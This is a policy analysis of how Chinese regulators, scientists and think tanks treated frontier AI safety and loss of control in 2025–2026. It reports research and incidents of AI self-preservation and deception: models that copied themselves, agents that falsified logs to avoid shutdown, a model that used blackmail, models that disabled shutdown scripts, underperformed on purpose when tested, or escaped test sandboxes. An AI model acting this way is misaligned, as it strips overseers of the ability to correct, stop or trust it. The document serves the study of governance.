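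On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting at WAIC on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, with more than 70 participants. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that participants included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, India and elsewhere. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing of frontier models and named three main dangers: misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and the erosion of people's ability to think. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scale for rating how well developed an organisation's safety measures are. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role safety institutes should have.

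The presentations were more technical than the speeches in Paris, but the work was still by Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, and the organisers announced no joint testing with a foreign institute. Beijing was meanwhile building a more formal channel for AI diplomacy. At the same conference, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Unlike CnAISDA, that organisation will have member states, so CnAISDA may keep to the narrower job Xue described in Paris of talking to other countries' safety institutes.

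## 2025: growth comes first while official warnings grow more specific

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It came close to the best American models on many tests, and anyone could download it. The next day Ding Xuexiang warned about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership body, called unchecked international competition in the technology a "gray rhino", a very likely but neglected danger, and said that China "will not engage in reckless international competition".

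Ding heads the party's commission on science and technology, so AI was part of his job. Concordia AI points out that top officials have rarely called a specific risk a gray rhino, and that government action tended to accompany such warnings in finance. But he was speaking to foreigners while American export controls limited China's access to chips, which gave China its own reasons to want a slower race. He also said that a driver on a highway can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, which supports faster development as much as it supports safety measures.

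### The DeepSeek effect

In public, China's leaders treated R1's success mainly as an economic opportunity. On the day the model came out, Premier Li Qiang hosted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at a symposium. Less than a month later, on 17 February, Xi met Liang and other entrepreneurs to discuss the private economy.

At the legislature's annual session in March, Li used his report on the government's work to add "large models" and robots to the previous year's "AI+" initiative, which promotes wider adoption of AI. He did not mention AI safety, but one of the report's drafters told a press conference that AI should develop "under the premise of ensuring safety". The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, wrote for the first time of building safety and ethics into AI research and applications, which Concordia AI considered the most encouraging signal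 of the session. The commission also announced a venture fund for new technologies, including AI.

In August the State Council turned AI Plus into a full plan. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT's report on AI safety governance, describes a "flywheel" in which innovation leads to new uses of AI, which lead to more innovation. The report also quotes a line in which the State Council calls for stronger safety capabilities and agile governance involving many parties, but sets no limit for any model.

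Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the party hopes AI will help with falling prices and an ageing population. A plan with these aims depends more on hospitals, factories and government offices using AI than on China being first to build AGI. Officials therefore have a strong reason to worry about unreliable products, which would put customers off, but a weaker one to worry about what a laboratory's most advanced system might do before it is sold.

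### AI joins the list of emergencies

AI safety appeared more often in security planning than in economic planning. On 25 February the government released a new National Emergency Response Plan, replacing the 2005 version. The plan lists AI safety among the risks officials should monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a Politburo study session on building a safer China, Xi placed AI under public security, together with disasters, workplace accidents, and food and drugs. He wanted officials to act before such dangers appeared.

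The Third Plenum's decision had grouped AI with similar concerns in July 2024. Within eight months, officials had copied that single clause into the country's ordinary emergency planning, though Concordia AI found that detailed measures for frontier AI were still missing.

Security officials and the scholars around them also discussed AI risk. In the party journal *Qiushi* in April, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave AI as his only example of new technology. He said it could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power, and he called for more risk assessment. Concordia AI suggests that he was concerned about loss of control because he repeated the slogan "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", but this is weak evidence because leaders have often used the phrase to mean national control over the technology. Chen also accused advanced countries of maliciously blocking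 those trying to catch up.

Scholars outside government were sometimes more direct. Lu Chuanying, who teaches international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued in a journal run by *People's Daily* that existential risks from AI belonged on the national security agenda. He warned against using AI systems that nobody fully understands to command nuclear weapons. He also wanted China to set up an institution to coordinate government, industry and researchers, with the American AI Safety Institute as a possible model.

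An essay from a research centre with close ties to the security authorities shows how a warning about AI can also support faster development. Its author wanted to prevent the misuse of AI in chemical, biological and nuclear fields and rejected the idea of developing first and governing later. But the author also listed developing AI more slowly than other countries as a security risk. If falling behind is a security risk, officials can defend almost any acceleration on grounds of *anquan*.

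The State Council's first white paper on national security, published on 12 May, was more cautious still. It called for systems to oversee and evaluate AI safety and for faster work on AI-related legislation. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), it did not name any specific type of AI risk.

### The April study session

The Politburo's second study session on AI, on 25 April, produced the year's most important official wording on safety. Xi asked for "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Concordia AI calls this one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. The government also wrote of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI for the first time.

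The three systems make sense as a sequence. The first is for continually checking what new models can do, the second for deciding which results are alarming, and the third for acting on the alarm, which requires the power to do things like suspend a service. Xi did not assign any of these jobs. The official summary did not specify which dangers he had in mind or mention generative AI or AGI.

Most of his speech was about development. He wanted breakthroughs in basic research, self-reliance in advanced chips and software, and support through tax breaks, government purchasing and finance. Four days later he visited a centre for AI start-ups in Shanghai.

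Xi also said that AI could be a "global public good that benefits humanity", another first for the government. He meant AI itself, which he wanted developing countries to share in. The scientists who signed the statements at Oxford and Venice had used similar wording to recommend something quite different, calling AI *safety* a global public good.

The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer-vision specialist who had run Xi'an Jiaotong University from 2003 to 2014 and been a delegate to three party congresses. He had rarely discussed large models in public and had signed none of the IDAIS statements. In July he said at WAIC that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it controlled its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that rushing to deploy AI might give a country or company a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human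 oversight. Concordia AI, which follows such speeches closely, reports that he had not spoken publicly on frontier safety before.

The Politburo may have heard the same warning in April, but a slide shown in July is poor evidence of what Zheng said behind closed doors three months earlier. He might have formed his view while preparing the lecture, or afterwards. The leaders did not choose a lecturer known for warning about catastrophe.

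TC260 put Xi's wording into practice in September by issuing guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They cover harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems, and sort incidents into four levels of severity. AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security would be at the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data one level below. Under the guidelines, companies should set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their systems and report serious incidents to regulators.

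These are useful habits for a company to have before something worse happens. But Concordia AI notes that TC260 mentioned AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and did not mention loss of control. If a laboratory's agent copied itself to an outside server without permission, its safety team would have trouble finding the right category for the incident.

### Why there was no AI law

In its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, the State Council said it was preparing a draft AI law for the legislature. In 2025 it promised only to advance "legislative work for the healthy development of AI". By then, the legislature's Standing Committee had also committed only to strengthening research on the subject.

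Zhang Linghan, the law professor who led one of the two main expert drafts, said in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily* that the plan was changing rather than stalling. She argued that AI affects too many areas for one statute to cover. The government would first add AI clauses to laws already under revision, such as a clause on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law, and issue "small, fast, and targeted" rules, with a comprehensive law to come later. Concordia AI broadly accepts this explanation.

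Zhang had reason to be optimistic about a law she had helped to draft, but later events fit her account. Regulators could already act through departmental rules and standards. Legal scholars also disagreed about whether China needed a comprehensive AI law, as Zhou Hui, who leads the other drafting team, acknowledged. The desire for growth probably mattered too, though no official gave it as the reason. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is less flattering to the scholars, reporting that they kept debating intensely while the government became more cautious, and that much of the debate seemed to have little influence on policy.

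Zhou's team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its model law in August 2023 and revised it in April 2024 and March 2025. All three versions would require licences for high-risk uses of AI. The third added protection for employees who report serious dangers or falsified safety assessments. It would create reporting channels inside companies and in central government, and penalise retaliation. This could matter a great deal for advanced models because Chinese companies assess their own systems, so employees may be the only people who know that results were altered.

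The third version would also let developers train open-source models on copyrighted material from the internet unless the owner had opted out, and would give companies some protection from copyright claims. It would require the government to review its AI rules and change or abolish any that held back innovation or compromised safety. Concordia AI found few other changes to the team's safety proposals.

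In an essay that May, Zhang and a colleague proposed exempting non-commercial open-source developers from some duties, such as registering their algorithms, but only if the developers published their data sources and risk assessments and built in safeguards. They feared that models stripped of their safeguards could become "breeding grounds" for misuse. Some of the proposed safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse, would be hard to maintain once others had copies of a model.

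Later in the year, the two teams' leaders wrote an article for *Science* with co-authors from Alibaba, DeepSeek and elsewhere. They praised Chinese regulation for leaving scientific research and open-source release largely alone. But they also said the misuse of open models could create "extreme risks", recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, and urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about safety. This is one of the few such requests that a DeepSeek employee has signed.

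Zhou went much further on his own. In an essay covered by Concordia AI late in 2025, he cited scientists' warnings that a superintelligent system might threaten human survival, and proposed a "safety valve" that would give the State Council legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of a particular high-risk technology. He wanted strict conditions on this power to prevent officials from abusing it. The proposal would cover unreleased models, which the 2023 rules on generative AI did not.

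However, Zhou intended the safety valve to follow a comprehensive law, and China had no such law. News outlets were still reporting on expert drafts in October 2026, more than three years after the State Council announced that it would prepare such a law.

### The Shanghai conference

Li Qiang opened WAIC on 26 July 2025. He said, much as he had a year earlier, that humanity should always control AI and that its risks were attracting wide attention. His attendance was more significant than his remarks, because no official of his rank had attended before 2024. He also announced that China wanted to set up a global AI cooperation organisation, probably based in Shanghai.

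The conference then released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Several concern safety:

- shared platforms for safety testing, with countries recognising each other's results
- a system for exchanging information about threats
- safety guidelines for open-source communities
- ways to trace the misuse of AI
- more spending on research into safety and on how models reach their answers

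The plan was much more concrete than the initiative Xi had announced in October 2023 but carried less authority. It came out in the conference's name, not the central government's, and Concordia AI found no public body responsible for carrying it out. Mutual recognition would be especially difficult because other countries would have to trust Chinese testers who spend much of their time on political content, and Beijing would have to trust foreign laboratories that test for other things.

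IDAIS held its fourth meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, just before WAIC. Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and a founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun signed the resulting "Shanghai Consensus". At the earlier meetings, the scientists had described the danger largely as a future one. This time they wrote that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

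They asked developers to give assurances of safety, governments to agree on red lines that others could verify, and funders to support research into AI that is safe by design. They now described the red lines as limits on behaviour, whereas three of the five Beijing lines had forbidden an ability, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack. Behaviour is probably easier for rival governments to check, since they can look for evidence that a system did something. But a developer could build a system capable of great harm without crossing a line, as long as the system had not yet done any harm.

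Hinton, Yao and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Hinton separately met a vice-minister of science and technology and told him that AI must remain under human control. The official accounts mention safety but not which risks the participants discussed. CAICT's analysts did read the scientists' Venice and Shanghai statements, and summarise both in their January 2026 report.

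### From red lines to tests

At the conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that shows how a developer might apply red lines. It covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that runs without control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. For each, the developer watches for early-warning signs, which the laboratory's director calls yellow lines, and tries to keep the model from reaching a red line beyond them. Concordia AI, which is not a neutral judge because it co-wrote the framework, describes it as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models.

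A companion study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied these lines to 18 leading models. In another experiment, the laboratory's researchers tested whether models would copy themselves without being told to. They gave each model an ordinary job, then gave it a reason to copy itself, such as a sudden rise in the system's workload or a cut in its computing resources. They recorded whether the model saw a need to intervene, whether it intended to make a copy, whether it succeeded, and whether it checked that the copy had achieved its purpose. According to Concordia AI, more than half of the 21 models tended towards what the researchers called uncontrolled self-replication.

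The laboratory and its academic partners tested seven of that year's models on realistic hacking tasks. Some could exploit a single weakness, but none got past real cyber defences.

This work matters for policy because a state-backed laboratory did it and a regulator could use it, but no regulator or company was required to follow the framework. Public discussion of safety at WAIC had hardly grown. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance, up from 15 the year before.

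### What changed in Framework 2.0

On 15 September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, under the CAC's guidance. TC260 had presented the first version as a way to build consensus. The second is much more useful to engineers, with over 30 measures arranged by stage of a system's life, from research to everyday use. During research, for example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model if something goes wrong.

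The drafters wrote about weapons in far more detail than before. They warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge reaches the wrong people, not that an AI system escapes human control. They feared that terrorists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches for documents and bases its answer on them. They wanted developers to exclude sensitive material on these weapons from training data.

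Filtering the training data would reduce a model's knowledge of weapons, but a model with a search tool could still look up the missing information. The developer would also need to control the model's searches and answers.

TC260 also gave the first authoritative Chinese account of the risks of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model has learned) are free to download. It warned that faults in a popular model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". Its only technical measure was to assess more carefully how faults spread, which does nothing about the criminals. Sheehan and Singer find this measure unsatisfying, but they consider it significant that TC260 acknowledged the risks at all, because the government had generally supported open release.

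Loss of control in the usual sense also became more prominent. The first version listed it last among the risks, but in the second, TC260 made preventing it a governing principle. TC260 also added an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control, meaning that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. It suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, so that an operator could stop a system at once.

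Chinese commentators thought this was the important part. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called it a "major leap" and wrote that the framework should protect "the long-term survival of humanity" (China Daily, 2025). Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Neither was a detached observer, but the CAC published Wang's commentary on its own website.

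However, a developer can use the stop button only on its own copy of an open model. TC260 proposed the button as its main safeguard against loss of control and acknowledged in the same document how widely open models were spreading, but it did not explain how the button would work for them.

The new version also grades risk on a five-level scale, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An assistant that recommends museums would presumably be near the bottom, but the same model might rise several grades if a power company let it run part of the grid. Because intelligence is a separate factor, regulators could treat a very capable model more strictly even if few people used it, which the CAC's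 registry was not designed to allow.

TC260 wanted each industry's regulators to adapt the scale, and ten days after publication it invited organisations to help write a formal standard. Sheehan and Singer describe the scale as "a bit bureaucratic" and rather general, but they expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. They also think the framework was meant mostly for Chinese readers, because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event.

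TC260's record with the first framework supports that expectation, with a qualification. Within four months it had mapped 24 existing and future standards, including planned ones on loss of control. But the standards it finished and put into effect over the following months included those on labelling AI-generated content, a long-standing concern of the CAC.

The framework and the AI Plus plan also conflict in places. TC260 added a class of wider social risks, including a sharp fall in demand for traditional labour and students losing the ability to learn by themselves. Both are consequences of widespread AI use, which the State Council was calling for. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China was giving development more weight than risk, in both official statements and actions, but that the technical detail might turn a largely symbolic concern with safety into a real one.

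### What the law required

On 28 October 2025, the legislature made its first changes to the Cybersecurity Law since 2017, including a new article on AI. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research and supply data and computing power. It will also improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight.

All of these are tasks for the state. The article is in a chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, and Concordia AI found that it places no new obligations on AI developers and does not mention specific dangers, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. Still, the legislature had written AI risk monitoring into a statute, and had done so by amending an existing law, as Zhang Linghan had predicted.

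Three national standards for generative AI took effect in November. They were formally voluntary, but they contained the requirements that companies had to meet in practice. Concordia AI reports that the final text still omitted the passage on frontier risks that the drafters had dropped in 2024. The drafters also cut the share of human labels for fine-tuning that must serve safety/security purposes from 30 per cent in the draft to 3 per cent, although each of the 31 listed risks needs at least 200 examples.

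### A medium-to-low priority

On 24 November CAICT published a 58-page report ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind them. Grave risks already found in current systems came first. Data leaks by chatbots in some industries were a medium priority, because they happen often but do less damage. Loss of control over AGI was a medium-to-low priority. CAICT's analysts rated its severity as very high but thought it unlikely in the near term, and they called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

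An official with a limited budget could defend this ranking, since it makes sense to address existing problems first and nobody can inspect an AGI that does not exist. But the method works poorly when the possible harm has no upper limit. A small chance of an irreversible disaster may deserve more attention than a common nuisance, and work on safeguards that take many years to invent has to start while the danger still looks remote. CAICT gave risks lower priority if the technology was immature, which made it likely that officials would start this work late.

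The think tank CAICT's own testing reflects the same priorities. CAICT tested 15 open models for writing code (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek) and rated two of the 15 high-risk. Concordia AI reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in almost a third of attempts. ChinAI notes that CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, so customers could not tell which models to avoid.

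CAICT's tests for behaviour such as power-seeking or hostility to humanity had become less visible. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out that the May 2025 update of CAICT's safety benchmark reported only on hallucination, in which models make things up. The November report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's head, had warned about it in July.

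Three days after CAICT's report, the State Council published a white paper on arms control. It described the risks of combining AI with chemicals with both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believes this was the first time the central government had made that point in a policy document of its own. China had recently co-hosted a workshop on the subject with the international chemical weapons watchdog, which may explain why the white paper mentioned chemicals but not AI-assisted biological weapons.

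In their January 2026 report, CAICT's analysts described two experiments in which models resisted control. OpenAI's o3 avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and a model from Anthropic resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of trials. But the analysts also wrote that governments and industry around the world had turned from large-scale risks to the ones that hold back the use of AI in business.

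## 2026: loss of control in the texts of regulators and leaders

In November 2025, CAICT's analysts ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term. In 2026, far more senior officials began to speak of it more urgently. Xi raised it in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies, according to Rebecca Arcesati of Merics in DigiChina's forum on his July speech. By September, TC260 was describing models that had already refused to shut down.

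The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), had no settled meaning for AI. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no definition of it in Chinese writing on the subject. The paper distinguished between a machine no longer working as its rules or users intend and people losing the ability to manage it. An office assistant that deletes the wrong files is out of control in the first sense. The scientists who signed the IDAIS statements were mostly worried about the second. In 2026, officials used the word in both senses, but they usually meant the first when writing about AI agents.

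### Rules for agents

AI agents gave regulators a practical reason to address loss of control. Early in the year OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, attracted so much attention that Chinese cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings. TC260 had already made agent safety one of six priorities in its 2026 plan for AI safety standards, and in the spring it published a 90-page report on it. The report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats.

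Most of the threats are everyday failures, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of a tool, or one agent's mistake spreading to others. Concordia AI, a member of TC260's new working group on AI safety, sees some concern about human control in two of the proposed remedies: limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms that let people intervene. TC260 also proposed eight new standards and wanted six of them within one to two years, probably starting with a basic security framework.

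Meanwhile, Chinese researchers were finding that agents misbehaved in ways such standards might miss. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something malicious. Concordia AI reports misalignment rates above 65 per cent in eight of the ten. Agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid their errors to keep running. Models with stronger reasoning did not behave better. They deceived less but more often openly justified breaking the rules. A Fudan University team found that weak agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their actions. A standard that relies on an agent's own logs would therefore work worst for the most capable systems.

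On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on agents, which the CAC introduced to the press in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The three bodies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Alongside those risks, the phrase most naturally means a malfunction. They wanted developers to become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

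CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes these as rules that "require" developers to act. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, written by lawyers, calls the text a policy document, which is closer to its legal status. It notes that a company can still be liable under existing law for what its agent does. For instance, if a customer-service agent that should only look up orders starts issuing refunds, a court or regulator might find that the company gave it too much authority.

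China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told CNA it would be the first of its kind in the world. Most of TC260's standards are formally voluntary, but companies would have to comply with this one. It could therefore turn the scientists' concern about loss of control into binding duties, the fourth step of the scale set out earlier, at least for agents. How fully it addresses that concern will depend on whether it requires tests for agents that deceive their testers or resist being switched off, or only for careless use of passwords and tools.

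### Xi in Shanghai

Xi opened WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. He said that, with AI advancing so quickly, the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI quotes this line near the start of its collection of Chinese statements. Arcesati believes it was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI. She also notes that this was a public speech to a domestic and foreign audience, whereas outsiders had seen only summaries of his most substantial earlier remarks on AI.

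Xi had called for "controllable" AI since 2018 and for human control over it since 2023. Officials could read "controllable" as a demand for domestic chips or obedient chatbots, but it is harder, though not impossible, to read "loss of control" that way.

The rest of the passage resembles his earlier speeches. In the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he discussed safety after innovation and industry. He called again for laws and regulations, and for the monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems he had asked for in April 2025. He also opposed overstretching national security, Beijing's usual complaint about American technology controls.

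The specialists in DigiChina's forum differ on what Xi meant. Arcesati is not convinced that China's leaders share the international AI safety community's worry about alignment, meaning whether a system's goals match what people want. She sees one possible sign that they do in Xi's distinction between "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself, and "secondary" ones, which come from its use. But an essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech used a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's judgement and power. A society could lose that kind of control by becoming dependent on machines, even if they work perfectly.

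Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, thinks the prominence of safety in the speech matters more than any single phrase. She writes that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, and that Xi had also given it more substance at a national science conference a few days earlier. She thinks the change came because Chinese models had nearly caught up. While they lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate applications instead. She leaves open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still made only modest demands on developers of the underlying models.

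Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. She also thought Xi had made clear that China was not ready to give up open-source AI. Those two policies will be hard to combine, because a company cannot recall an open model after releasing it.

### The third framework

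TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee organised research institutes, companies and two specialist bodies, one of them the CAC's data and technology centre, to draft it under the CAC's guidance.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and each gain speeds up the next. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control. Gao Wen and his co-authors made much the same argument in 2021, but about a future AGI, whereas TC260 described the process as under way. TC260's warning was much milder than their conclusion that an intelligence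 explosion would be catastrophic by default.

The wording on loss of control changed similarly over the three versions. In 2024 TC260 said only that it did not rule out a future AI competing with people for control. In 2025 it added that this scenario could begin with a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control a principle. In 2026 it kept the principle and named agents whose behaviour gets out of control as a prominent risk to prevent.

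It also gave examples. Under the safety risks of models, TC260 listed behaviour that departs from expectations, such as taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators and refusing users' instructions. A box then describes cases reported in the industry:

- Some models refused to stop when told to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue a task.
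- Some noticed that they were being tested, and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores, and then into real systems outside it.

The last case closely resembles an intrusion in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had called for particular vigilance about such escapes.

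These examples weaken CAICT's reason for giving loss of control a low priority. By CAICT's own method, a model that disables its shutdown script deserves a higher rank than a hypothetical AGI. But the examples also show that the meaning of "loss of control" had shifted towards failures that engineers can observe and try to repair. TC260 still treated a broader escape from human control as a possible "derived" risk, in the same category as AI's effects on society, culture and ethics.

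Much of the official phrasing came from Xi. TC260's principle on loss of control repeats his July list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, and both end with keeping AI under human control. The preface takes its guiding principle of stronger risk awareness and secure, controllable AI from the same passage. Committees like TC260 normally repeat a leader's language after a speech. The descriptions of misbehaving models come from industry reports instead.

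### Innovation first

In a single sentence, the drafters gave development and safety equal weight, called promoting innovation the "first priority", and called preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance. An official could cite the sentence in support of any of these positions.

They supported the first priority by recommending regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies can test new technology with some tolerance for mistakes. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary on the framework, reports that the sandboxes would have entry standards for each sector and conditions under which companies are exempt from liability. For the other priority, TC260 promised timely action against threats to human survival and research into shared guidelines for catastrophic risks. Its principles do not name any capability at which a developer should stop.

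TC260 was also franker about open models in the third version than in the second. It acknowledged that people can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticised closed models, because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders struggle to check them. In Paris, Fu Ying had made a similar case against secrecy.

TC260 had mentioned AI-driven attacks only briefly in its 2025 emergency guidelines, but now gave cyberattacks their own heading. It warned that an agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack another system, and cited tests in which advanced models had completed several stages of a simulated attack or connected to outside networks.

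TC260 also counted American policy among the risks. The same part of the text that covers models resisting shutdown lists, as an "inherent" risk of AI, countries that use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software and services. The classification is odd, because a chip shortage may delay a developer but does not make its model misbehave. But it shows how broad the term *anquan* remained, even in a text with detailed evidence of loss of control.

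The most practical addition is a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. According to OhmyNews, each agent would have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, and a person would have to approve high-risk actions. When retiring an agent, its operator would revoke its credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure, and notes that China had already issued a standard on agents' identities.

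These precautions are sensible for a company's own agents. A hospital, for example, could let an agent read appointments and propose changes, but require a nurse's approval before it altered a prescription. The precautions would do less about an agent built on a downloaded model, because its operator may ignore the advice. They would do least about an agent that had copied itself to a machine outside the company's control, since withdrawing its credentials is useful only if it still needs them.

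### What developers had to do

Of the year's main texts on AI safety, few put a legal duty on developers, and the most prominent ones put none.

| Text | Date in 2026 | Did it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics review measures | April | Yes: their own or an outside committee must review AI projects |
| Policy on agents | May | Not by itself, though regulators may build on it |
| Xi's speech at WAIC | July | No: it guides the party and the state |
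| Framework 3.0 | September | No: it is voluntary |
| Mandatory standard for agents | Still in drafting in September | Not yet |

The ethics measures received much less attention abroad than the speech or the framework, but they may matter more to a laboratory. The industry ministry and nine other institutions issued them on 2 April. According to Concordia AI, companies, universities and research institutes must now have an ethics committee examine AI projects in advance, and certain high-risk work needs a further expert review. The draft required institutions to set up a committee only "where conditions permit", but the ministries removed that qualification. An institution may hire an outside service centre for the reviews, but the same centre can't do both reviews of one project.

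This partly closes a gap in the 2023 rules on generative AI, which exempted systems that a developer did not offer to the public. A committee can now question a project before anyone has used its results. However, the committee is usually the developer's own, and it may ask about privacy or discrimination without considering whether a model could escape control. Concordia AI expects the effect to depend on the details of implementation, including standards that CAICT and another institute are preparing.

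The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the legislature kept AI legislation in its 2026 work plan but that no official draft of a comprehensive law had appeared. A year earlier, Geopolitechs had explained that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules and kept its influence through TC260's annual updates.

Companies still took some precautions. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September, and in October curbs on Kimi's use for cyberattacks and a new safety department at ByteDance. Concordia AI's own monitoring was less encouraging. Its May headline was that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold.

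### The scientists in 2026

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the declaration of the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), dated 3 June. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had started the series with Yao and Zhang at Ditchley Park, also took part.

The signatories focused mainly on misuse. They warned that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They asked states to recognise the common threat, protect critical infrastructure, strengthen safeguards on advanced models and build capacity to evaluate them. They described loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems as one of the broader challenges ahead.

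In Shanghai a year earlier, the scientists had concentrated on systems that undermine their creators' control. This time they gave loss of control less space, just as Chinese officials were starting to name it in public. They had not necessarily become less worried, since governments that distrust each other can agree more easily on keeping weapons from criminals than on limiting their own laboratories. The declaration's one-year forecast also gave governments a reason to act soon.

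Scientists also remained close to the regulators. Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen both spoke at Concordia AI's forum at WAIC in July, where the subjects included recursive self-improvement and open models. Zhou chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and two months after the forum TC260 included recursive self-improvement in the preface to its framework. He is an obvious candidate for having brought the idea to TC260, but the subject was already widely discussed and TC260 did not credit any individual.

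### The reply to calls for a slowdown

In mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for moderating the development of the most advanced AI, after Anthropic researchers publicly warned of human extinction. Chinese state media took these calls as an attack on China. On 13 September the Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The next day China Daily described the three companies' calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

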